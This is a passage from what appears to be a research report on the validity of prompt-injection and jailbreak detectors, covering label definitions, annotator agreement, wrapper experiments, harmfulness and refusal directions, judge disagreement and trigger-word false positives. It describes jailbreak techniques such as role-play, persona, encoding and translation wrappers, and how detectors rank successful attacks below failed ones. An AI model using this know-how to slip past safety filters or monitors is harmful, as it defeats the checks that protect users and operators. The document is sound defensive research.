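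Even the harmful label is not quite a label for malicious intent. The plain harmful examples include a request to diagnose whether the sender's symptoms amount to a psychotic disorder. An operator may have good reasons to stop a chatbot from answering, but the request does not seem malicious.

### How Prompt Guard lost a label

The first version of Prompt Guard, from July 2024, had three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), jailbreaks included explicit attempts to override the operator's instructions, and the injection label covered indirect prompt injections. Meta advised developers to filter third-party text for both injections and jailbreaks, but to filter users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users need some freedom in how they talk to an application.

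Prompt Guard's injection label was easy to misuse. *PromptShield* (2025), which compares injection detectors, found that Prompt Guard labelled "hello!" an injection. When asked, Meta's developers said that the jailbreak label was closer to the usual definition of prompt injection, so *PromptShield* used that label in its tests. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta publication, the injection label was never meant for direct user dialogue, and developers would not expect dialogue-like text in third-party data. The result for "hello!" therefore makes some sense, because a greeting to the model would be out of place on a web page and the detector had no information about where the text came from.

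The second version has only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta calls the change a simplification, and it had also found the injection objective too broad. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* also lists a new training objective that reduces false positives on unfamiliar data. The "malicious" label requires an explicit attempt to override instructions, so it does not simply combine the two old positive labels. Meta's original example of an injection, an aside asking an assistant to recommend one product, no longer clearly qualifies.

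### One positive label, several meanings

Researchers often reuse and combine prompt collections. The positive labels of the five below have different meanings and come from different kinds of evidence.

| Data set | What a positive prompt is | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | A short, direct request for something harmful | Its authors' judgement |
| JailbreakBench | One of 100 kinds of misuse under OpenAI's usage policies, each with a benign counterpart | Its authors' judgement |
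| MalwareBench | A request for malicious code, in a jailbreak wrapper | The request inside the wrapper |
| WildGuardMix, the part from real conversations | A message that OpenAI's moderation service considers harmful | Another classifier |
| Innoc2Scam-bench | An ordinary-looking request that led four language models to write code with scam links | Services that identify malicious web addresses |

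Innoc2Scam-bench labels prompts by the outcome they actually led to. Young and Moody note that none of its 1,559 prompts states a malicious purpose, and a programmer could send one in good faith. A detector of harmful intent should pass such prompts, so if a developer adds them to a pooled data set with the label "malicious", the detector's correct answers will be counted as errors.

The labels from OpenAI's moderation service have a different weakness. The WildJailbreak paper, which also used the service, warns that it sometimes misses subtle unsafe prompts. A detector trained on the service's labels will tend to miss the same kinds of prompts.

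Hassan and colleagues trained on nine data sets containing 408,556 prompts. One data set supplied 252,956 of them, or 62%, so its definition of "malicious" would dominate a single detector trained on all the prompts. They instead trained a small classifier on each data set and gave each its own threshold, because a score of 0.5 may not mark the boundary between malicious and benign for every classifier. Differences in the labels may be one reason, but separate training runs can also produce differently scaled scores.

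SingGuard's developers judged that merging public data sets directly would give inconsistent training labels, so they mapped each set's categories to their own taxonomy, had language models check the result, and set aside ambiguous cases for further annotation. This can make the labels follow one definition, but it doesn't show that the definition covers only one property.

### How far annotators agree

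*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few published figures for human agreement on whether a prompt is harmful. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 pairs of a prompt and a response. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree, was 0.55 for harm in the prompt, 0.50 for harm in the response, and 0.72 for whether the model had refused.

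If half of the judgements are "harmful" and half are "benign", two annotators would agree on half the prompts by chance. A kappa of 0.55 then means that they agree on about 78% of prompts and disagree on more than a fifth.

Kappa doesn't measure why annotators disagree. They may apply one definition more or less strictly, a difference that statistical models can estimate, or one may respond to the topic and another to the apparent purpose. The wording of the task allows both. Rao and colleagues describe their aim as identifying malicious intent, but the annotators judged "prompt harmfulness", and a prompt can be harmful to answer without any malice behind it, as with the request for a diagnosis.

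The final labels leave out some of this uncertainty. Rao and colleagues used the majority vote and removed items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. A prompt therefore gets the same label from a two-to-one vote as from a unanimous one. In a separate check of 500 training items, GPT-4's prompt labels matched the annotators' majority on 92%. This is evidence that a model can reproduce the majority's labels, but it doesn't show whether those labels reflect intent.

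Collapsing Rao and colleagues' three judgements into one loses more information. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of cases in which a single safe or unsafe verdict contradicted the WildGuard labels. Many of the contradictions had causes other than annotation mistakes. In some, the model refused but then gave harmful help. In others, a benign prompt contained sensitive terms, or the two policies placed the boundary between safe and unsafe differently.

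Young and Moody found no comparable agreement statistic for the labels in any of their thirteen collections. Some collections rely on their authors' judgement and others on automatic checks. JailbreakBench includes 300 human judgements for calibrating its automated judge, but no figure for agreement on each prompt.

### What the text cannot settle

More careful labelling could remove some of these conflicts, but it cannot supply information that the prompt lacks, and two of the things people want a detector to find are at least partly outside the text.

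Intent belongs to the person sending a prompt. If 100 people send the same question about a weakness in a common door lock, and three of them are burglars, a detector that sees only the text has to give all 100 the same score. At any threshold, it will either flag 97 innocent people or pass three burglars, and more training data will not change that. Treating intent as a property of the request avoids this problem by convention, because the label then describes what the words ask for rather than what the sender plans to do with the answer.

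Attackers can exploit the difference. ASTRA, one of the thirteen collections, has prompts that present malicious requests as legitimate work, such as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Its developers attached a written explanation of the harmful purpose to each prompt, which Young and Moody found in no other collection. A professional with permission to run the test might send nearly the same words, and a deployed detector receives no such explanation.

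Whether a text is an injection depends on whether its source had the authority to instruct the model. Suppose an online shop tells its own assistant to recommend one product over all others. This may be bad advice to customers, but the shop is entitled to give the instruction. If a manufacturer hides the same sentence on a web page that the assistant reads, it is an injection. Meta acknowledges in its documentation for the first Prompt Guard that the same prompt can be benign or malicious depending on the application. Hassan and colleagues identify injections by their structure, a harmful instruction embedded in a harmless task. A detector can look for that structure in the text, but the structure doesn't show whether the source was entitled to give the instruction.

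A prompt's text can be evidence of malice even if malice is not a property of the text, because every construct has to be inferred from something else. A psychologist can learn something about a student's anxiety from sweaty palms, for example. Few ordinary web pages give orders to a language model, so an order on a web page is evidence that its author is trying to take control of the model. Meta tested the first Prompt Guard on documents containing indirect injections and similar documents without them. It caught 71.4% of the injections with a false positive rate of 1.0% and an AUROC of 0.966, without any information about who had written each document. Meta also observes that less motivated attackers tend to use familiar phrases, which are easy to detect.

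This reply successfully defends detectors, since a score can be useful even when the text doesn't settle whether a prompt is malicious. But it also makes the score's meaning depend on who is writing, because a familiar attack phrase is weaker evidence of malice in a security teacher's message than in a stranger's email. An attacker can also remove some of the evidence by wording the order politely, even though their intent is the same.

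Operators can supply some of the information missing from the text. They usually know whether a passage came from the user or from a web page, and Meta's advice to filter the two differently used that knowledge outside the detector. They seldom know what a user intends to do with an answer, so authority is often easier to establish than intent.

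## Experiments that keep the request and change the attack technique

Adding a wrapper to a request should not change its score for harmful intent, but it should raise its score for attempts to get past safeguards, even if the request is harmless. Researchers can look for either pattern by comparing each request's scores with and without a wrapper.

### One request, two versions

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench and wrote a plain and a wrapped version of each, 400 prompts in all. They used five wrappers: a fictional role-play, a claim of official authority, a simulated assistant without safety filters, an agreeable opening for the model to continue, and a research pretext. They applied each wrapper to 20 harmful and 20 benign goals, so the intent could not be inferred from the wrapper alone.

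Their detector measures attention, the numbers that set how much each part of a text influences a language model's processing of the rest. Earlier attention-based detectors took this measurement at positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper could change the score by moving those positions. Luo and colleagues instead insert three learned vectors at a fixed point before the user's message and measure the attention from the end of the input to those vectors. A classifier they trained on 2,000 prompts from another data set, BeaverTails, converts the result into a score from 0 to 1.

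μ is the average score of a group of prompts. Its first subscript is 1 if the requests are harmful and 0 if not, and its second is 1 if they have a wrapper and 0 if not, so μ₁₀ is the average for harmful requests without a wrapper.

| Effect | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (τ_H) | ½[(μ₁₀ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₀₁)] | 0.521 |
| Wrapper (τ_W) | ½[(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀)] | −0.094 |
| Interaction (τ_HW) | μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀ | −0.257 |

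A score that measured only intent would have no wrapper effect and no interaction, while one that measured only technique would have no intent effect and a large positive wrapper effect. This score is much closer to a measure of intent, but its interaction is not zero. Solving the three equations shows that harmful requests scored 0.65 higher than benign ones when plain and only 0.39 higher when wrapped. The wrappers raised the average score of benign requests by 0.03 and lowered that of harmful requests by 0.22. Prompts with both harmful intent and an attack technique therefore tended to score as less malicious than prompts with harmful intent alone, which is hard to reconcile with either definition.

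Wrappers made it harder for the detector to tell harmful requests from benign ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803. They also made the attacks more effective, raising harmful outputs from the main target model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 in 100 to 27 in 100.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other ways of reading the model's internal state, three of which insert nothing into the input. All four had negative interactions, between −0.284 and −0.431. Llama Guard did better, with an interaction of −0.070 and an AUROC that fell only from 0.875 to 0.840. How much a wrapper disguises intent therefore depends on the detector, and a developer who wants to measure intent has some reason to prefer a detector that wrappers barely affect.

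### Successful attacks got lower scores

Pairing each of the 27 successful attacks on Llama with each of the 73 failed ones gives 1,971 pairs. The successful attack had the higher score in only 22% of them (outcome AUROC 0.220, 95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so the score tended to rank failed attacks above successful ones.

The reversal also appeared among plain harmful requests, where the outcome AUROC was 0.128, so the wrappers did not create it, although only five of those requests succeeded. This is plausibly because Llama tends to refuse the requests that look most harmful, so the ones it answers also score lower on the detector. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping weakens the features their score relies on and separately changes the processes that govern compliance, but their experiment can't identify the cause.

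They also sent the same prompts to two other models while keeping the Llama-based scores fixed:

| Target model | Harmful outputs from 100 plain requests | From 100 wrapped requests | Outcome AUROC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 27 | 0.220 |
| Mistral | 68 | 70 | 0.491 |
| Qwen | 5 | 10 | 0.163 |

The wrapped prompts and their scores are identical in all three rows, yet the score is nearly unrelated to success on Mistral and inversely related to it on the other two models. Mistral answered most of the plain requests, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of wrapping. Still, a single score per prompt could correctly rank the chance of success for every model only if the models failed on the same prompts.

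Stronger attacks, including some that automatically search for effective wording, gave a similar result, with a pooled outcome AUROC of 0.313 across seven attacks. Counting these attacks and the comparisons between models, 12 of 23 results were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. The tests share one pool of 200 goals, however, and Luo and colleagues estimate that together they provide only about as much evidence as 2.5 independent tests.

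They then used the score as a filter. They set the threshold on benign prompts for a nominal false positive rate of 5%, and the actual rate was 5.7%. The filter blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). At a nominal rate of 10%, it blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

The filter is still better than none, since it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have for the same number of wrongly blocked benign prompts. But among the attacks that got through, the share that succeeded rose from 27% to 35%, so passing the filter was not a sign that an attack would fail. The backwards ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the successful attacks that the 5% filter missed. Over half were prompts that it would have missed even without a wrapper.

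The internal measurements do contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on outcomes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts when no goal appeared in both the training and test data. It reached 0.875 on wrapper types absent from its training data. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, whose wrappers are more varied, its AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple word-based classifier. The original score failed to predict success largely because its developers had trained it to recognise harmful intent.

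The main result rests on 27 successes, and three of the five wrappers produced only two each. The successful attacks had a lower average score for every wrapper, but there are too few of them to measure the effect for each wrapper separately. All the models are also small and open, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the three-model comparison, and these experiments don't show that the reversal would hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

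### Construct, outcome and decision validity

Luo and colleagues distinguish three claims that people make about a score, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Construct validity:** the score ranks prompts correctly by the property its developers trained it to detect, here harmful intent.
- **Outcome validity:** it ranks successful attacks above failed ones, for a named target model and judge.
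- **Decision validity:** a threshold keeps the error rates that the operator chose it for.

Their detector did well on the first claim, did badly on the second, and had trouble with the third. With a threshold they set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 3% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. With a threshold chosen for those prompts, it would have caught 25% at the same false positive rate. Its AUROC there was still 0.850, so its ranking of prompts held up better than the original threshold did.

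This use of "construct validity" is much narrower than Cronbach and Meehl's, because it requires only agreement with a label. An experiment with encoded text in the same paper shows why agreement with a label isn't enough. Attackers sometimes disguise requests by encoding them, for example in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. A statistic that measures only how varied the characters are, without using a language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the benign prompts too, the detector fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

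Both versions had the same labels. In the first, encoding was a confound, so the detector appeared to detect harmful requests when it was detecting encoded text. A benchmark of encoded attacks and ordinary benign prompts has the same flaw, even if it is carefully labelled.

### Separating the goal from its framing

If intent and technique are different properties, a developer can try to measure them separately. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) did this for attacks that keep a harmful goal but present it in a more acceptable way. They call the underlying request the goal and its presentation the framing. Framing is close to what this report calls technique, but it also includes some surface style.

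Farzam and colleagues describe a target model's decision as a weighted sum. A task has a vector of rewards r and a vector of penalties b, and the framing F sets the weights ω(F). The model complies if ω(F) · (r − b) exceeds a learned threshold. Changing the framing can therefore turn a refusal into compliance even though the task, its rewards and its penalties stay the same. This account is theoretical. Farzam and colleagues borrowed it from research on how framing affects people's choices and did not observe it inside a model.

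GoalFrameBench is a data set built from known jailbreaks and benign prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote these to change either the goal or the framing while keeping the other the same. Adding each goal as a plain request brought the total to 6,269 prompts. These were combined into 86,824 pairs with the same goal in different framings and 89,419 pairs with the same framing around different goals.

They then trained a small network to convert a language model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. Its training minimises the sum of three kinds of error:

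L = L_contrastive + λ_orth L_orth + λ_recon L_recon

The contrastive term pulls two prompts' goal vectors together if the prompts share a goal and pushes them apart otherwise, and it does the same for framing. The orthogonality term penalises overlap between a prompt's two vectors. The reconstruction term ensures that the two vectors together keep enough information to recover the original activations. The two λ values weight the orthogonality and reconstruction terms.

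The vectors only partly separated the goal from the framing. Farzam and colleagues measured the separation with η², the share of the variation in a vector that a given factor accounts for. In Llama 3, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal vector and the framing for 18%. In the framing vector, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%, so the vector meant to isolate the framing reflected the goal almost as much. The split was clearer in Qwen3-4B, where the framing accounted for 29% of the variation in the framing vector and the goal for 20%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately accept some overlap because not every goal makes sense in every framing. For example, a request for a recipe would fit awkwardly into a story about a bank robbery.

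Their detector, FrameShield, learns what the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts look like and flags prompts whose vectors are unusual. On GoalFrameBench, the version that chooses which layer of the model to read was more accurate than JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, for all eight language models tested. The gain was smallest for Llama 3 (0.76 against 0.75) and largest for Qwen2.5-7B (0.94 against 0.66).

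A second comparison, on the jailbreaks GoalFrameBench started from, is less convincing. FrameShield's simpler version had higher accuracy than JBShield on three of four models. On F1, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms, it tied with JBShield on one model and scored lower on the other three.

FrameShield judges how a prompt presents its goal, so even a perfect version would not measure harmful intent. This approach helps with new goals, but a request for a banana bread recipe inside a jailbreak role-play should also score as unusual. An operator could pair FrameShield with a score based on the goal vector and decide which combinations to block, though leakage between the vectors limits how independent the two scores would be.

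### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A detector that reads activations can also confuse whether a request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the two correspond to different patterns inside chat models.

Chat software usually adds a few tokens (words or pieces of words) after the user's message to mark its end. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations at the last token of the message with those at the end of the whole input, after the added tokens. The useful cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the message, the answered harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the input they resembled answered harmless requests. The refused harmless requests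 resembled other harmless requests at the end of the message and refused harmful requests at the end of the input.

The difference between the average activations of two groups defines a direction, which researchers can add to the activations for a new prompt. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. In their example of a bomb request, the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", whereas a harmfulness direction should push the answer toward "Certainly".

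A reader of the online post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal" describes the direction's effect of producing words of refusal, and that the direction may not represent a decision to decline. This casts more doubt on the label "refusal" than on the distinction between the two directions, because they still had opposite effects on the answer.

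Follow-up work in 2026 supports a partial separation. One way to measure the separation is the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two directions nearly coincide in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and separate towards the final layers.

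Chua and colleagues also found that attack techniques differ in which of the two directions they suppress. A persona attack, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Rewriting the request persuasively did the reverse, and hiding it in computer code suppressed both. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that the model still registered as harmful, while wrapping lowered the harmfulness scores in the experiment of Luo and colleagues. A single score from one place in the model could catch the persona attack but miss the other two, even though all three prompts ask for the same thing.

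The harmfulness signal also returned once the model began to write its answer, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack. By then, the refusal signal usually came too late to change the answer. Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models in which the two signals rise together, both in the prompt and in the answer. This cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama by a factor of 4.67. Training can therefore change at least part of the separation between the two signals.

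These results don't prove that there are exactly two constructs. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which many directions can produce refusal. The post by Zhao and colleagues mentions that harmfulness directions may vary by risk category, which would make "harmfulness" a family of related signals. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) again found harmfulness and refusal only "partially distinct" in attacks spread over several messages.

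The harmfulness direction may also be confounded. Chua and colleagues calculated theirs from 300 requests in AdvBench and 300 ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as intent, so the direction could partly represent topic or style. Two scores can also be correlated when the cosine between their directions is near zero. If most of the harmful requests in a data set also trigger refusal, both scores will rise together there.

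### The judge decides what counts as success

Whether an attack counts as successful depends on a judge, usually another language model or a classifier, that decides whether the output is harmful. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to identify the 27 successes on Llama. When they used Qwen3-14B to judge the same outputs, they got only 14 successes, all among the original 27. The outcome AUROC stayed at 0.220, so the reversal doesn't depend on which of these judges is used.

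Some of the other results depend on which model judges whether an attack succeeded. Best-of-N, one of the stronger attacks, tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the one that works best. It succeeded for 94% of goals when Llama Guard 3 was the judge and 26% when Qwen3 was. The outcome AUROC was 0.35 with Llama Guard 3, meaning that higher scores were somewhat associated with failure, and 0.54 with Qwen3, meaning that scores had almost no relation to success.

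Judges disagree partly because they use different definitions of a successful jailbreak. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes definitions ranging from any response that isn't a refusal to one that is relevant to the harmful goal, factually correct, complete enough to use, and in the right order if it gives steps. A confidently written poison recipe that doesn't work would meet the loosest definition but not the strictest.

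In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attack's measured success depended heavily on the scoring method. The study tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which models have little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a check for refusal phrases, 94 according to a trained classifier, and 4 according to a model that followed a written rubric. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers reviewed 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The study is small and has no significance tests, but a gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is unlikely to be noise.

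The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times to Llama 2 without any wrapper, and the rubric judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, compared with none when each was sent once. A detector would give each request the same score every time.

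*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to isolate the judge's role. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under one classifier and Llama 3 did under OpenAI's moderation service, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

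The classifier rejected many responses to requests for fake news or reviews, which may reflect a stricter idea of harm, whereas the moderation service mistakenly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the prompt asked from whether the output could cause harm, but judges tend to merge the two questions. The outcome label therefore has a problem similar to the prompt score's, because one label can combine two different measurements. The human labels come from one annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

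Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an attack with a success rate of 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku when scored by a rule-based check. With ChatGPT as judge, the rates were 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku.

Studies that compare judges with human labels reach very different conclusions. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the best of six evaluators agreed with people on 92.3% of one data set and 95.2% of another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human labels, reports that judges performed only slightly better than chance.

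The choice of responses probably explains much of the gap. Human labellers in the coin-flip study saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removes the obvious refusals that any judge gets right, so the study measures accuracy only on suspicious cases. Mu's first data set includes refusals. The second leaves them out, but both data sets come from developers of evaluators in the comparison, including the winner. The human labels also differ, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work.

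Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. A classifier trained on such judges' labels can learn their shared mistakes along with real success. Luo and colleagues' outcome-trained classifier fell from 0.930 to 0.883 when they used Qwen3's labels. So few successes were left that they could no longer tell whether the classifier was predicting which requests succeed or only which wrappers do.

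## Experiments that change intent, topic words or style one at a time

If a score measures harmful intent, it should rise when a prompt's purpose becomes harmful and stay the same when only the wording changes. Researchers have tested this by adding wrappers to prompts and by rewriting prompts to change the purpose, remove the harm, add alarming words or switch to another dialect. A rewrite seldom changes only one property, since a new purpose needs new words, so each result depends on how well the experiment held the other properties constant.

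### The same task for different purposes

Suppose three people ask how to find out whether a router has a weak password. One says the router is hers, one doesn't mention an owner, and one wants to check a neighbour's router without the neighbour noticing. A detector of sensitive topics would score all three questions about the same, while a detector of intent would score the one about the neighbour highest.

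*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts that follow this pattern. Each set has a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of one task. The dual-use version could serve either a legitimate or a harmful goal. Each set also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt, for a total of 805 prompts.

They started from unsafe prompts in an existing data set and had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reduce each one to a neutral summary of its task. GPT-5.4 then wrote the three versions, keeping the harm domain, type of help, level of detail and complexity the same. Claude checked that each version had the right intent and that the three still matched, and they dropped sets that kept failing. Four student annotators reviewed the remaining prompts. They accepted the intent of 97.8% of the dual-use prompts and all of the others, and thought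 92.8% of the prompts sounded human.

Uppaal and colleagues gave the prompts to 20 language models and had Claude grade the answers for harm and helpfulness. They did not test detectors, so the results show how well chatbots adjust to intent, which is related to detecting it but is a different skill.

GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar share of safe answers overall, but GPT-5.4 more often answered all three versions of a task safely. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1 that scores every unsafe answer as 0, the 20 models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model can often do little to help safely with a malicious request.

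Answers to the dual-use prompts were the least stable. Each model answered five wordings of every dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and they were mixed for 25%. The five wordings have the same meaning, so intent can't explain the mixed results. Some of the variation may be due to chance, since most of the models ran at their default settings, which make answers vary between runs. The grader was also less reliable on dual-use prompts. Its ratings, on a harm scale from 0 to 3, differed from the average human rating by 0.78 for these prompts, compared with about 0.2 for the benign and malicious ones.

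In a follow-up, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had apparently missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often recommended limits that they had not followed. A label that records only whether the answer was unsafe would not distinguish these two failures.

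### Training a detector to state the intent

A developer might get a detector to respond to intent by having it write down what the user wants before it gives a verdict. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this. The study used 1,275 hard prompts from WildGuardMix, for which an ensemble of classifiers estimated a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators wrote a sentence describing each user's goal and labelled the prompt for harm. Agreement between annotators on the harm labels had a kappa of 0.55, and their labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels on only 72% of the prompts, so even people who think explicitly about intent often disagree on difficult cases.

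Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 0.749 across five public benchmarks without fine-tuning, and 0.792 after fine-tuning on the annotated prompts to write the intent and then the label. The gain of 0.043 may overstate what intent contributes, since fine-tuning on labels alone might also have helped.

A comparison between two models trained by reinforcement learning is cleaner. Both had to state the intent, but one was rewarded for a correct label in the right format, while the other also had to describe the intent faithfully. The first scored 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.807 to 0.830) and the second 0.836 (0.824 to 0.847), so the intervals overlap slightly. Scores rose most on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations (from 0.685 to 0.743), and on XSTest, which checks for overreaction to harmless prompts with alarming words (from 0.904 to 0.958). They fell on two other benchmarks.

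Another method trained the model to prefer the human description of intent over wrong ones. The best run raised the fine-tuned model's score from 0.792 to 0.812, but across ten runs the method's two versions averaged 0.795 and 0.786, almost no different from the fine-tuned model.

A model can also state the intent correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. Ferrao and colleagues found a few cases in which two of their models described the user's goal in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels, apparently because one of them still reacted to keywords. About 30% of the fine-tuned model's errors persisted under both versions of the preference method and under reinforcement learning. Modelling intent probably helps a little, most clearly on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

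### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

The reverse experiment removes the harm from a prompt but keeps its form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They then had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, while the grammar and length stayed the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

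They then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts so they no longer sounded like the originals. The table shows the probes' accuracy when the ordinary training prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

| Language model | Harmful data set | Original test | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
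| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so the probe should label them "benign". An accuracy of 24.4% therefore means that it flagged 75.6% of them. Across all 24 combinations of model and data that Wang and colleagues tried, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%, so the false positive rate was between 63% and 92%. Rewording the prompts lowered the false positive rate to between 0% and 17%. Neither version asked for anything harmful, so the difference must come from form.

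Changing the classifier made little difference. A logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts correctly.

The original tests could not have revealed this problem. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on the same data, using only counts of words and short word sequences. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, close to the probes' 98% or more. Since a classifier that only counts words does nearly as well as the probes, a high score on these tests doesn't show that a detector recognises harm.

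The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. But many of these prompts have the same "how to" form as harmful requests, so the form may also have contributed to the figure.

### Is the training data to blame?

A defender of harm scores could reply that these experiments discredit the training data but not the idea of a harm score. The training data contained AdvBench's style of request only with harmful content, so the probes could not have learned that the style was irrelevant. They might learn this from a better data set.

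Wang and colleagues provide some support for this reply. When they asked the three language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in four data sets. The models therefore seem to contain more information about harm than the probes extract. But this test used the original prompts, on which the word counter also did well. Testing the models on the cleaned prompts would have been much more informative.

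*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, provides stronger support. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The detector learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers fixed this by balancing harmful and harmless examples in each language.

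The reply is right that a developer can remove a confound from the data. But operators still can't read scores from detectors already trained on unbalanced data as amounts of harm. Balancing also works only for confounds that someone has thought of. The HaloGuard developers could fix the problem with script because they had noticed it, but a detector may have learned other shortcuts that no one has looked for.

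### Trigger words

Prompt-attack classifiers similarly tend to flag harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. To measure this, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) listed words that rank much higher by frequency in injections than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, called NotInject, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The four open-source detectors tested each classified fewer than 60% of these prompts as harmless. One of them, from the company ProtectAI, flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

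Li and Liu also exposed the bias directly by running their own detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so each word the detector flagged was one it had learned to associate with attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless prompts from these words and added them to the detector's training data.

NotInject alone doesn't show how much trigger words contribute to false positives, because its prompts may be unusual in other ways. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts that had three of them and tested the detectors again. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

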